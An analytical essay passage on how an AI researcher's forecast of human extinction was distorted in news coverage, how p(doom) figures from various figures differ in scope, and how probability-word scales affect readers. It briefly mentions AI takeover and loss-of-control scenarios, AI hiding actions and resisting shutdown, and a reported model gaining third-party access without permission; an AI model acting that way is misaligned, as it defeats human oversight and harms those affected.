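Other versions of the forecast changed more. Maxwell's article appeared on SFist, a San Francisco news site. The News International, in Pakistan, published *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), and 650 KENI, an iHeart radio station in Alaska, published *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026). Scribner (2026) explained the subject to newcomers in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, on the news site Axios, and the Greek site ERT Open drew on that article in *Στο κατώφλι ενός... ΑΙ Αρμαγεδδώνα* ("On the threshold of an AI Armageddon"). Shendruk (2026) criticized the forecast in a newsletter piece, *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Auton AI News, a small site, published Chen's (2026) report *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*.

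The table compares single headlines and sentences from these versions. They were hand-picked from one episode, so they show what kinds of change happened but not how common each kind was. They also can't show what readers concluded.

| Version | Event | Time limit | Condition | Speaker | Probability | Stated risk compared with the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None | Hubinger | More than 10% | |
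| CBS News, headline | AI "could kill all humans" | None | None | An Anthropic researcher | More than 10% | Unclear without a deadline |
| Tom's Hardware, headline | AI "could kill all humans" | Next 10 years | None | An Anthropic safety researcher | More than 10% | About the same |
| Maxwell, headline | AI kills "all humans" | 10 years | None | An Anthropic researcher | 10% | Slightly lower |
| Maxwell, opening sentence | AI could "kill all humans" | "In the future" | No proper safeguards | Hubinger | 10% | Lower |
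| The News International, headline | AI "could kill all humans" | None | None | Anthropic researchers | None | Unknown |
| 650 KENI, headline | AI could "kill all humans" | "Soon" | None | An Anthropic researcher | None | Sooner, but with no number |
| Scribner, opening sentence | AI kills off humanity | Next decade | None | AI researchers | "Non-zero" | Much lower minimum |
| ERT Open, opening sentence | AI wipes out humanity | Next decade | None | AI researchers | "Not zero" | Much lower minimum |
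| Shendruk, later restatement | AI destroys us | By 2030 | None | Hubinger | More than 10% | Higher |
| Chen, headline | AI kills us | By 2030 | None | Coxon | 10% | Higher |

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of the coverage. A simple count of articles would be misleading because many are copies. For example, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), published by News Radio 830 KHVH in Hawaii, is the same iHeart story that KENI ran in Alaska.

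Copies can mislead readers too, because someone who sees the forecast on five sites has still seen only one person's estimate. Lichtenberg refers to what economists call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people encounter it, whether or not it is true.

### Headlines and the articles below them

Articles often included the number that their headlines left out. The News International gave "greater than 10%" in its subheading, and KENI gave it in the first sentence, along with the ten-year limit. Maxwell's article quoted ">10%" below a headline that gave the figure as simply 10%. Chen's summary points correctly attributed the odds of above 10% over the next decade to Hubinger, not Coxon. Readers could learn most of the forecast from these articles, but not from the headlines alone.

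A headline that says "could" instead of giving a number might raise or lower a reader's estimate. People typically take "could" to mean about 40%, but some find the idea of human extinction absurd.

A headline can also turn a forecast into another kind of statement. Newport's headline, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presents Hubinger's estimate as a threat by his employer, although Newport quotes the post accurately below it.

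Shendruk's newsletter goes in the opposite order, quoting Hubinger's number and deadline correctly near the top. A few sentences later it gives the figure as "a one in ten chance", and soon after that as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030", which is the wrong deadline. Shendruk was arguing that such numbers deserve no trust, so she had no obvious reason to make this one more alarming.

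Two of the retellings involved AI. KENI's page is tagged "ai-assisted" but doesn't specify what the AI did. Its article kept the number and the ten-year limit, and also reported that present models pose little risk. The summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) is labeled AI-generated and gives no probability. It describes the forecast event only as systems that "could threaten humanity", but also reports that Anthropic's alignment lead shared the concern and admitted that the company has no clear solution. Two examples are too few to show which result is more typical.

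### Where "by 2030" came from

The 2030 deadline almost certainly comes from Coxon. He wrote "by the end of the decade" and Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", phrases that are easy to confuse. Axios's first article about the posts, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), opens with a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", then quotes both men's deadlines correctly. The News International gives Hubinger's deadline as both "within the decade" and "within the next decade".

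Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, so reports can fairly say he thinks AI could kill everyone by about 2030. But he gave no number for that date, and moving his 10% there makes the forecast considerably more pessimistic. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would grow to about 22% by September 2036. The risk probably isn't the same every year, since Hubinger is worried about systems that don't exist yet. Even so, the same probability over less than half the time means a higher average risk per year.

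KENI's "soon" also makes the danger sound closer. Axios explained in its first article that nobody was warning of an imminent threat from today's AI. The researchers feared what would happen once AI could improve itself.

### Who made the forecast

The plural "researchers" in The News International's headline is accurate, because Hubinger had written "we" and his colleague Samuel Marks had also posted that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)". The headline would have been wrong only if it had attributed Hubinger's number to the whole group. Fortune (2026) ends its quotation of Marks just before the parenthesis, which narrows the event to extinction alone, much as retellings of the AI Impacts surveys did.

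Several versions confused Hubinger with Coxon, the center of the story. Chen's headline attributes the number to Coxon. In a PBS interview transcribed by the Minnesota broadcaster TPT, the anchor Geoff Bennett refers to "a roughly 10 percent chance" that "he" had given, apparently meaning Coxon. Briefly's *Shut It Down* makes the reverse mistake and calls Hubinger a former employee.

These mix-ups leave the number almost unchanged but could affect how far a reader trusts it. Coxon told Axios that he had quit two months before his shares would have vested and had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value (*Scoop*, 2026). Hubinger still worked there, weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public, and some people suspected him of using fear as marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A reader who worries about that motive has reason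 to discount Hubinger's forecast more than Coxon's, but might also give it more weight because Hubinger leads research on the problem he was describing. Red Hot Cyber's *Over 10% Chance AI Could Wipe Out Humanity, Says Anthropic Researcher* (2026) obscures that role by describing him as a cybersecurity specialist.

### A flat 10% and an added condition

Hubinger gave a minimum, but several writers reported it as a single value. Maxwell wrote "10%", Bennett "roughly 10 percent" and Shendruk "one in ten". The change is small if Hubinger had 11 or 12% in mind, but large if he had 25%. Tom's Hardware kept "more than" in its headline but dropped it in a joke underneath, which called the odds "just slightly less" than those of the New York Jets football team reaching the playoffs. That comparison implies an upper limit, which Hubinger didn't state.

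Maxwell's opening sentence adds that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence may have prompted this condition, but he didn't make his forecast depend on safeguards. Adding the condition implies a lower overall risk, because the 10% would no longer apply if proper safeguards were in place. Maxwell's sentence also replaces the ten-year limit with "in the future".

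Some reports changed the forecast more subtly by attaching the number to the word "could". Hubinger used the word in one sentence and gave his number in the next, but CBS and Tom's Hardware joined them into a "more than 10% chance" that AI "could" kill everyone. Taken literally, that may be the chance that extinction is possible, not the chance that it happens. A separate CBS video description, under the title *Anthropic model gains access to third-party organization without permission, company says*, avoids this problem by first reporting the claim that "AI could kill all humans", then adding that Hubinger gave it a more than 10% chance within the next decade.

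Fox Business dropped "could" from its headline, and Gold (2026), another critic of such estimates, also dropped it in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Their versions sound more alarming than CBS's headline but are probably closer to what Hubinger meant. Hubinger had just written that the outcome was possible, and people don't normally follow that with an estimate of how likely it is to be possible.

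In *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Axios tried to explain why the number sounds so different to different audiences. Among AI researchers, according to the article, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while most people would never accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane or a drug. The article compares the forecast to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the *next generation* of aircraft ends in catastrophe. This is fairer than Aza Raskin's 2023 comparison, which applied the 10% to the plane viewers were about to board, because it matches Hubinger's distinction between present models, which he considers low-risk, and future ones.

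### How "more than 10%" became "non-zero"

Scribner's article changed the probability the most. It opens with AI researchers publicly acknowledging "a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity in the next decade". If Hubinger is right that the chance is above 10%, it is also non-zero, but so is a one-in-a-million chance, and a reader would probably take the phrase to mean much less than 10%. The sentence also describes the researchers as shaking the world, so it is as alarming as the other reports despite giving a lower minimum.

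Scribner's wording is defensible, because it described several researchers and only Hubinger had given a number. A chance above zero was all that Hubinger, Coxon and Marks had clearly agreed on. People at Anthropic also use the phrase. In May 2026 its co-founder Jack Clark told an Oxford audience that in some plausible scenarios AI had "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. Nothing shows that Scribner took it from Clark. Still, "one of them put it above 10%" would have been just as accurate and would have kept Hubinger's figure.

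Scribner's words "non-zero chance" link to Axios' first article, which quotes Hubinger's figure in full, so a reader could find the number with one click. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, which was also on the site that day, reports odds of "over 10%".

The Greek story on ERT Open can be traced to Scribner's article. It names Axios and links to the article, and its first sentence is almost a direct translation of Scribner's, including the statement that the probability "is not zero". The story may have come through the Greek newspaper Ethnos, because the page's topic links, a picture and an embedded post all point there. If Ethnos published the translation first, the forecast passed from Hubinger to Axios' first article, then to Scribner, Ethnos and ERT Open.

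The probability changed only once in that chain, when Scribner replaced a number with a word. The Greek version kept that word. In the experiments by Harris and colleagues, by contrast, every participant had to convert the probability and could change it again.

A short Chinese report, TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年"灭绝人类"概率超10%*, gives Hubinger's probability as over 10% within ten years and includes his view that present models pose little risk. Its writer had the number to work from, but the Greek version was translated from an opening that had already left it out, so translation itself wasn't the problem.

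## Can the statements of AI risk that are quoted side by side be compared?

News stories about Hubinger's forecast often put it next to other people's figures. Axios set it beside figures from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A week later, Shendruk defined p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction and printed a table listing Amodei at 10–25%, Musk at 10–30% and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at ">0%".

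The people quoted in this column were mostly answering different questions, and at least one of them never gave a number, so readers who rank them from calm to alarmed may be misled.

| Person | Usual entry | Event | Time limit | Condition or adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization | None | Seems to assume that the technology gets built |
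| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI catastrophe, often retold as extinction | None with this figure | Already allows for other people's opinions |
| Elon Musk | 20%, 10–20% or 10–30% | AI destroys humanity or "the world", in other writers' words | None reported | None reported |
| Toby Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction | 100 years from 2020 | None |
| Sam Altman | Above 0% | Not specified | None | Gave words, which someone else turned into a number |

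### Amodei's 10 to 25%

In July 2023, Amodei put the chance that "this will go wrong" at maybe 10 or 20%, as Oreskovic (2023) reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. By October he was giving the range that people still quote, a 10 to 25% probability of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization as a whole, which appears in Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All with Daniel H. Wilson*. The Blaze's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company* also quotes his next sentence, which gave a 75 to 90% chance that "this technology is developed and everything goes fine". The two ranges add up to 100%, so they leave no room for the technology never arriving, or for an outcome somewhere between catastrophe and fine.

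Later writers mostly kept Amodei's numbers but changed the event they referred to. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) reported a 10 to 25% chance that AI "could destroy humanity". According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom) in September 2025. He replied that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of "really, really well". The article defines p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, so its readers would naturally take his answer that way. Windows Central covered the same remark under the title *Anthropic CEO warns 25 percent chance AI threatens job losses*. After the Hubinger forecast spread in 2026, the programmer Ronacher, in *P(doom)* (2026), took Amodei's range from an online list and described it in his own words.

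| Retelling | Figure | What it is the chance of |
|---|---|---|
| The Blaze, wording of the web address | One in four | "Destroying humanity" |
| Axios, 2024 | 10–25% | AI "could destroy humanity" |
| Windows Central, wording of the web address | 25% | AI "threatens job losses" |
| Windows Central, text | 25% | "AI dooming us all" |
| Scribner | 10–25% | "A catastrophic outcome" |
| Ronacher | 10–25% | "Something bad happening" |
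| Shendruk | 10–25% | Human extinction |

Scribner's wording is the closest to what Amodei said in 2023. A disaster on the scale of civilization could be a war that kills hundreds of millions of people and leaves the survivors to rebuild. Amodei put the probability of such a disaster at 10 to 25%. If he thought one in five would end in extinction, his probability of extinction would be 2 to 5%. He doesn't seem to have given that fraction, so nobody can calculate his probability of extinction from what he said.

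One widely used online list also misdates the range, assigning all of it to September 17, 2025, when Amodei gave only the 25%. The same list dates an estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025, although Legg gave it in an interview published in May 2011. The later date seems to be when somebody looked the interview up. A reader checking how worried Legg is now would find an opinion fourteen years older than it appears.

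### Hinton and Musk

In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, a group that evaluates AI models, Hinton gave two figures. His own independent impression was above 50%, and his estimate after allowing for other people's opinions was 10 to 20%. Most lists include only the lower range.

Both answers are reasonable, because disagreement among well-informed colleagues is a good reason to move toward their views. The problem arises when someone lists Hinton's adjusted figure alongside unadjusted ones. Suppose Ann privately thinks the risk is 60% and Bob thinks it is 5%. The average of their private opinions is 32.5%. But if Ann defers halfway to Bob and publishes 32.5%, while Bob publishes 5%, the average of the published figures is about 19%. That average gives Bob's private opinion three times the weight of Ann's.

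In August 2026, Hinton repeated his 10 to 20% estimate to CNN. According to Scribner, he added that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". A table of estimates would leave out this caveat, which shows how little he thinks the number can be relied on.

Musk's estimate is harder to establish because sources report it differently. Axios wrote in 2025 that he had put his p(doom) "as high as 20%", and OODA Loop's *Behind the Curtain*, which summarizes another Axios column, gives the same figure for the risk that AI "could destroy the world". Scribner gives "around 20%" and Shendruk 10–30%. "As high as 20%" makes 20% the top of Musk's range, but in the other two versions it is near the middle. The only remark that Axios quotes directly contains no number: after releasing a new model in July 2025, Musk said AI would "most likely" be good, which would fit any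 of these figures.

### Ord's one in ten

The philosopher Toby Ord defined the event he was estimating more carefully than most people on these lists. In *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at one in ten. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilization or a permanent dystopia. His probability of extinction from unaligned AI in that period could therefore have been at most 10%. A list that put his 10% under the heading "human extinction" would present this upper limit as his estimate.

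Ord's estimate also covers only the next hundred years. One contributor to *Existential risk from AI survey results* points out that Ord saw a substantial chance that AI as capable as people would arrive only after that period. Part of his remaining 90% therefore covers futures in which nobody has built such AI yet. As with Hubinger's forecast, the risk given that somebody builds it within the hundred years must be higher than the overall figure.

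In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, gave an estimate of 50% that applies only if somebody creates superintelligence. Listing Ord's 10% beside Irving's 50% makes the two men look further apart than they probably are.

The same contributor compares about a dozen published estimates and suggests taking the result "with oodles of salt". A few words in parentheses per entry are enough to warn readers about the worst mismatches: one estimate stops at 2070, another is for extinction alone, and a third covers only one kind of alignment failure.

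### Words entered as numbers

Altman's ">0%" comes from a video interview in October 2025, in which he called the risk "big enough to take seriously". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also appears on one list as above 0%, with a note that he considers the risk "worth researching really carefully".

These entries are true, but like Scribner's "non-zero chance", they leave out almost everything the two men said. Altman's phrase suggests some minimum, but a reader can't tell what it is, because people might take a 0.1% risk of extinction very seriously and ignore a 0.1% risk of rain. Shendruk's table puts Altman in the first row, above people with ranges and high minimums, which makes him look like the least worried person in it, but nothing he said in that interview shows that his probability is lower than Amodei's.

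Scribner quotes Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and one of the best-known skeptics of AI catastrophe, as calling any estimate a wild guess, but also as saying that p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". To turn that into a number, a reader has to decide how likely a nuclear holocaust is and how much less "a lot less" means. A reader who puts a nuclear holocaust at 1% and takes the phrase to mean a tenth as likely gets 0.1%, while one who starts from 20% and takes it to mean a third as likely gets nearly 7%. Scribner sensibly left the comparison in words. Elsewhere, LeCun's estimate appears as "<0.01%", next to an earlier comparison with an asteroid wiping us out.

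A statement about other people's confidence can also end up as a forecast. In August 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote about a scenario in which someone develops transformative AI very soon. He didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario under 10% or over 90%. A list now gives Karnofsky's p(doom) as 10–90%, although he was describing which opinions he found reasonable. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed his estimate as 50%, with the caveat that this was for "a somewhat related question".

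Some verbal statements seem to contain two estimates. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He may have meant that the risk would be high if nobody responded to it, and that he expects people to respond. A list with one estimate per person would have to leave out one of these.

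### Christiano's separate probabilities

Paul Christiano, who led work on aligning language models at OpenAI until 2021, tried to prevent this kind of confusion. In April 2023, after listeners misread figures he had given on a podcast, he published a post, "My views on 'doom'", with a separate probability for each of several outcomes. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces the full list. In the table, "powerful AI" means AI that could make human labor obsolete.

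| What a reporter might mean by p(doom) | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems built by people take over | 15% |
| AI takes over, including AI that earlier AI systems build | 22% |
| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for any reason within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

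A reporter could honestly print any of these as Christiano's p(doom), and the highest is more than four times the lowest. The 20% for most people dying includes 9% for causes other than a takeover, such as a more destructive war during a period of rapid change. The 46% is the sum of three outcomes that don't overlap:

22% (takeover) + 9% (most people die without a takeover) + 15% (some other irreversible mistake) = 46%

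The last 15% covers outcomes such as a permanent dystopia or people "driving ourselves crazy". It is separate from the 15% for a takeover by systems that people build. Adding the 22%, 20% and 46% would give 88%, but would triple-count every takeover that kills most people.

The list has no figure for literal extinction. Christiano explained in a comment that by "most" he meant more than half of humanity. But his post, which he wrote to keep such events apart, attaches his own 9% estimate to two slightly different events. One line gives it as the chance that most people die for reasons other than a takeover, and a few lines later it is an "additional extinction probability". He agreed afterward that this was imprecise.

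Christiano's figures also depend on what people do about the risk. His 15% for a takeover by AI systems that people build assumes that people will try to prevent one. He would raise it to about 50% if nobody made any effort, though he thought "no effort" was too vague a condition to mean very much. He asked readers to treat all the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another.

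Six days after the post, Fortune and the Independent ran headlines with different numbers from the same podcast interview with Christiano. Bove (2023) quotes him giving both "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level and a 10 to 20% chance of a takeover in which many or most people die. Bove's headline in Fortune, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, used the lower figure, while Cuthbertson's (2023) in the Independent, *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*, used the higher one. Each headline has some basis in the interview, but someone who saw both might think that one had misquoted him. The phrase "ChatGPT creator" is also a problem, because Christiano left OpenAI the year before it released ChatGPT, and many readers would assume the headline was about Altman.

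Astral Codex Ten had listed Christiano at 10–20% that March, but a later list has him at 50%. His place in a ranking can therefore depend on which source the compiler found. The 10–20% estimate matches Hinton's usual entry, while 50% is far above it.

### The same 15% three years later

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In his announcement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He put this risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

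A table showing 15% in 2023 and 15% in 2026 would suggest that he hadn't changed his mind. But the 2023 figure, for a takeover by AI systems that people build, had no deadline, while the new one covers only the three years to September 2029. The same probability over such a short period is a much more urgent warning. His new estimates, 4% for the first year and 15% for all three, also imply that he expects the danger to grow. A steady risk of 4% a year would reach only about 11.5% after three years, so a total of 15% requires a risk of nearly 6% in each of the second and third years.

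Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted "meaningful risk" correctly, but reported Christiano's warning that "most people could die" without its two conditions. He expected people to lose control if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and said most people could die if they lose control. Axios printed both conditions. Omitting them turns a possible consequence of losing control into an unconditional warning, and Semafor's headline goes further by putting it under the words "human extinction".

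### Comparisons that do work

Two figures for different events can sometimes be put in order anyway. For any one person's beliefs at a given time,

P(extinction within 10 years) ≤ P(extinction within 100 years) ≤ P(existential catastrophe within 100 years)

because each event includes the one before it. Hubinger put the first of these above 10%, so he must put the last above 10% as well. Ord's figure for the last was 10%. If both men had runaway AI in mind, Hubinger was more pessimistic in 2026 than Ord had been in 2020, even though they estimated different events.

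This reasoning doesn't work for Hubinger and Amodei. Amodei's event includes disasters that humanity survives, and he set no deadline, so his 10 to 25% is only an upper limit on his probability of extinction within a decade. That probability could be higher or lower than Hubinger's. The comparison with Ord works because the higher estimate was for the narrower event.

There is also no standard way to convert a probability of catastrophe into a probability of extinction. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so extinction by that date makes up at least three-quarters of his p(doom). In Christiano's 2023 figures, futures in which most people die make up 20 of the 46 points, or 43%, and extinction's share is smaller because some of those futures have survivors. Multiplying both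 men's p(doom) by the same fraction would therefore give the wrong chance of extinction for at least one of them.

Readers of Scribner's article could easily make a false comparison. A chart above its p(doom) figures comes from a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which experts estimated the likelihood of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030. The estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information. The last figure falls within Hinton's range of 10 to 20%, but most people would presumably survive a catastrophe caused by false information. The 21.5% and 21% can't be added together, because one attack by a dangerous system could count toward both.

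### Risk ratings in words

AI companies also describe risk in words. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as "low". Its earlier reports had used phrases such as "very low". A reader who had just seen that an Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction above 10% might conclude that the company was contradicting him or had changed its mind within two months.

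The rating and the forecast are about different things. Anthropic rated one model's behavior, and a model can take an unsafe, high-stakes action without killing anyone. Hubinger forecast the effect of all AI over ten years, including systems that nobody has built. He had himself called the risk from present models low.

Some invented numbers show how both can be right. Suppose companies release ten generations of AI over a decade. The first nine each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the tenth, which is far more capable, has a 10% chance. The probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

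1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.9 ≈ 10.8%

An honest evaluator could rate the risk from each of the first nine generations "very low" while a colleague correctly forecast a risk of more than 10% for the decade. The nine reports would not be evidence against the forecast unless they also described the tenth generation.

The meaning of "low" also depends on what people are used to. A surgeon might fairly describe a 1% chance of death in a major operation as low, but an airline couldn't fairly say the same of a 1% chance of a fatal crash on each flight. A change from "very low" to "low" suggests that the risk has gone up, provided both ratings are for the same kind of event, but it doesn't show whether the risk rose by a tenth or became ten times as large.

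Scribner similarly summarizes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, in one sentence, writing that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. This claim is about what AI can do now and includes no probability, so someone with a p(doom) of 90% could agree with it. Scribner then lists what would have to improve first, including long-term planning, hiding actions from people and resisting shutdown. Christiano's 4% for the coming year, published the same week, is largely an estimate of how soon that could happen.

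## Do numbers, fixed scales or both together reduce the drift?

Many organizations that write about risk keep using probability words but publish a standard scale, a table that assigns a numeric range to each permitted word. Writers can look up which word to use, and readers can look up what it means. This should prevent many misunderstandings, as long as readers consult the table and everyone has the same one.

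### Three official scales

American intelligence analysts follow the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The table compares it with the NATO and IPCC scales.

| Word | American intelligence (ICD 203) | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | | | Under 1% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | | |
| Very (or highly) unlikely | 5–20% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 10–40% | Under 33% |
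| About even | 45–55% | 40–60% | 33–66% |
| More likely than not | | | Over 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 60–90% | Over 66% |
| Very (or highly) likely | 80–95% | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Almost (or virtually) certain | 95–99% | | Over 99% |
| **Word for a 15% forecast** | **Very unlikely** | **Unlikely** | **Unlikely** |

An American analyst who puts the chance of a coup at 15% has to call it "very unlikely", while a NATO analyst with the same estimate has to call it "unlikely". A reader who knows only the American table will take the NATO report's "unlikely" to mean 20 to 45%. The middle of that range is 32.5%, more than double the forecast, even though the writer and the reader both followed their official definitions.

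The IPCC also calls 15% "unlikely", but its ranges overlap. A 5% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely", so a reader can't tell from the table whether "unlikely" extends down to zero.

In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues found it startling that American and British intelligence, though close allies, disagreed about every phrase on their scales. The British scale they examined also had gaps. "Highly unlikely" stopped at 10% and "unlikely" covered only 15 to 20%, so the scale had no phrase for a forecast of 12%.

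Small risks fit these scales worst. ICD 203 has no word for anything below 1%, and NATO uses the same phrase for 0.5% and 9%. A forecast such as Hubinger's "more than 10%" could fall under several terms on any of these scales, because it gives only a minimum.

### Putting the range next to the word

Readers benefit much more from an official range when it appears in the sentence than when they have to look it up. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 924 people, about half of them Australian, to read eight statements from American intelligence reports. One statement said the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each statement, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers had in mind.

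| How readers could see the ICD 203 range | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By clicking a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| By moving the mouse over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The link did little because people rarely used it. Fewer than half of those who had it ever clicked it, and those who did looked up about two of the eight statements. Even among those who clicked, the overlap was only 44%.

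The overlap figures make readers look more confused than they were. Wintle and colleagues divided the part that two ranges share by the total range they cover. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15%, when the official range is 5 to 20%, shares 10 points out of 19 and scores 53%. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 70% has understood the word, but scores only 40% because the official range is wider, at 55 to 80%. The last column of the table is a better guide to how many people misread a word.

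Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2014 study of the IPCC's probability words, which covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers who could open the IPCC's table gave a best estimate inside the official range 27% of the time, while those who saw the range in brackets did so 40% of the time. According to Wintle and colleagues, people opened the table only about one time in eight.

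Agreement was low even with the numeric ranges in brackets, and the IPCC's use of open-ended ranges may be one reason. In another experiment, readers gave estimates further from the middle of the scale when "likely" came with "66–100%" instead of "more than 66%". People's opinions about climate change also influenced how they read the IPCC's sentences, and printing a range can do little to change that.

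### Leaving out the words

If the range accounts for most of the reduction in drift, a writer may not need the word. A later online experiment tested this with NATO's scale on 1,202 people from Canada and the United States. They read about 1,000 displaced civilians in danger. In the scenario, an analyst thought it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive, or that half would die. Some participants saw only the word, some only NATO's range for it, and some both.

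People who saw only the word gave a median estimate of about 50% for both likely and unlikely outcomes, even though they had just looked at NATO's list of words. The estimates of those who saw a range matched the scale much better, and adding the word made no difference.

About 11% of people who saw only the word gave 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimate, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Some people therefore seem unable to turn a probability word into a number, although the scenario's wording may have contributed. The analyst's sentence was about *half* of the civilians, and people who saw no other figure may have used that one. When the researchers left out everyone who had answered about 50%, the median estimates for both words fell inside NATO's ranges, though people who saw only the range still gave answers further from 50%.

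In one medical study, adding a word to a number seems to have made people's risk estimates less accurate. Knapp and colleagues (2016) described the side effects of a cancer treatment either as "common" with a figure such as "up to 1 in 10", or with the figure alone. People overestimated the risk in both cases, but by far more when they also saw the word. This fits the drug-leaflet trials, in which readers took "common" to mean a much higher risk than regulators intended. A word that readers already understand roughly as the scale defines it, such as "likely", should distort estimates less.

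### Agreeing with the scale and still missing the forecast

All these experiments measured whether readers agreed with the official range, not whether they learned what the forecaster believed. If a NATO analyst puts the chance of a coup at 15% and writes "unlikely (10–40%)", a reader who concludes that the chance is 35% agrees with the scale but is 20 points above the analyst's estimate.

Readers can also misinterpret the range in brackets. In "unlikely (10–40%)", the range defines the word, but a reader may reasonably take it as the analyst's uncertainty, even if the analyst is confident that the chance is between 12 and 18%. Ho and colleagues suggest that writers narrow the range when they can, for example by writing "very likely (90–95%)". The range then describes the forecast, and the word is just a rough label.

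A Canadian intelligence unit paired words with numbers in its estimates from 2004 to 2011. For example, its analysts wrote that it was "very unlikely (1/10)" that a country would start a war in the next six months. Alan Barnes, who led the trial, reported that the analysts resisted at first because a number might look like the result of a scientific calculation. They got used to the numbers, which Barnes thought made people pay more attention to the judgments behind them. This is one manager's account of his own project, but it covers eight years of actual work, unlike the experiments.

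### Scales built from what readers already think

Committees usually write standard scales without checking how people use the words. To build a scale from that usage, Ho and colleagues asked people how well different probabilities fit each word, averaged the answers into a membership function for each word, and set the boundary between two words where their functions crossed.

The researchers built the intelligence scale from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. On average, 79% of the British analysts' judgments fell inside the new ranges, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for Britain's own. They built the climate scale from Americans' answers and tested it on Australians and Britons. Between 40 and 50% of best estimates fell inside the new ranges, depending on the country and the method, compared with 25 to 27% for the IPCC's ranges.

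Part of this improvement came from using wider ranges, which people agree with more easily. A single word covering everything from 0 to 100% would get perfect agreement but convey nothing. The IPCC uses "very likely" for 90–100%, while the membership-function version uses it for 75–100%. That version also lets "likely" go as low as 40%, so a scientist could use it for something that will probably not happen. A scale built from usage better describes how readers understand the words, but a forecaster who needs to distinguish 80% from 95% would have to use a number.

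### After the first reader

There is much less evidence on how well these formats hold up when estimates are retold. All the experiments above test only the first reader, who can see the original sentence. The closest test of retelling is the small experiment by Salmen and colleagues, in which errors grew along the chain only when messages contained words alone.

In theory, a shared scale should limit the drift. If everyone in a chain uses NATO's table and reads each word as the middle of its range, a forecast of 15% becomes "unlikely", which the next person reads as 25%. That person also writes "unlikely", and the one after reads 25% again, so the estimate rises by ten percentage points and then stays at 25%. It rises again if the chain reaches someone with the American table, who reads "unlikely" as 32.5%.

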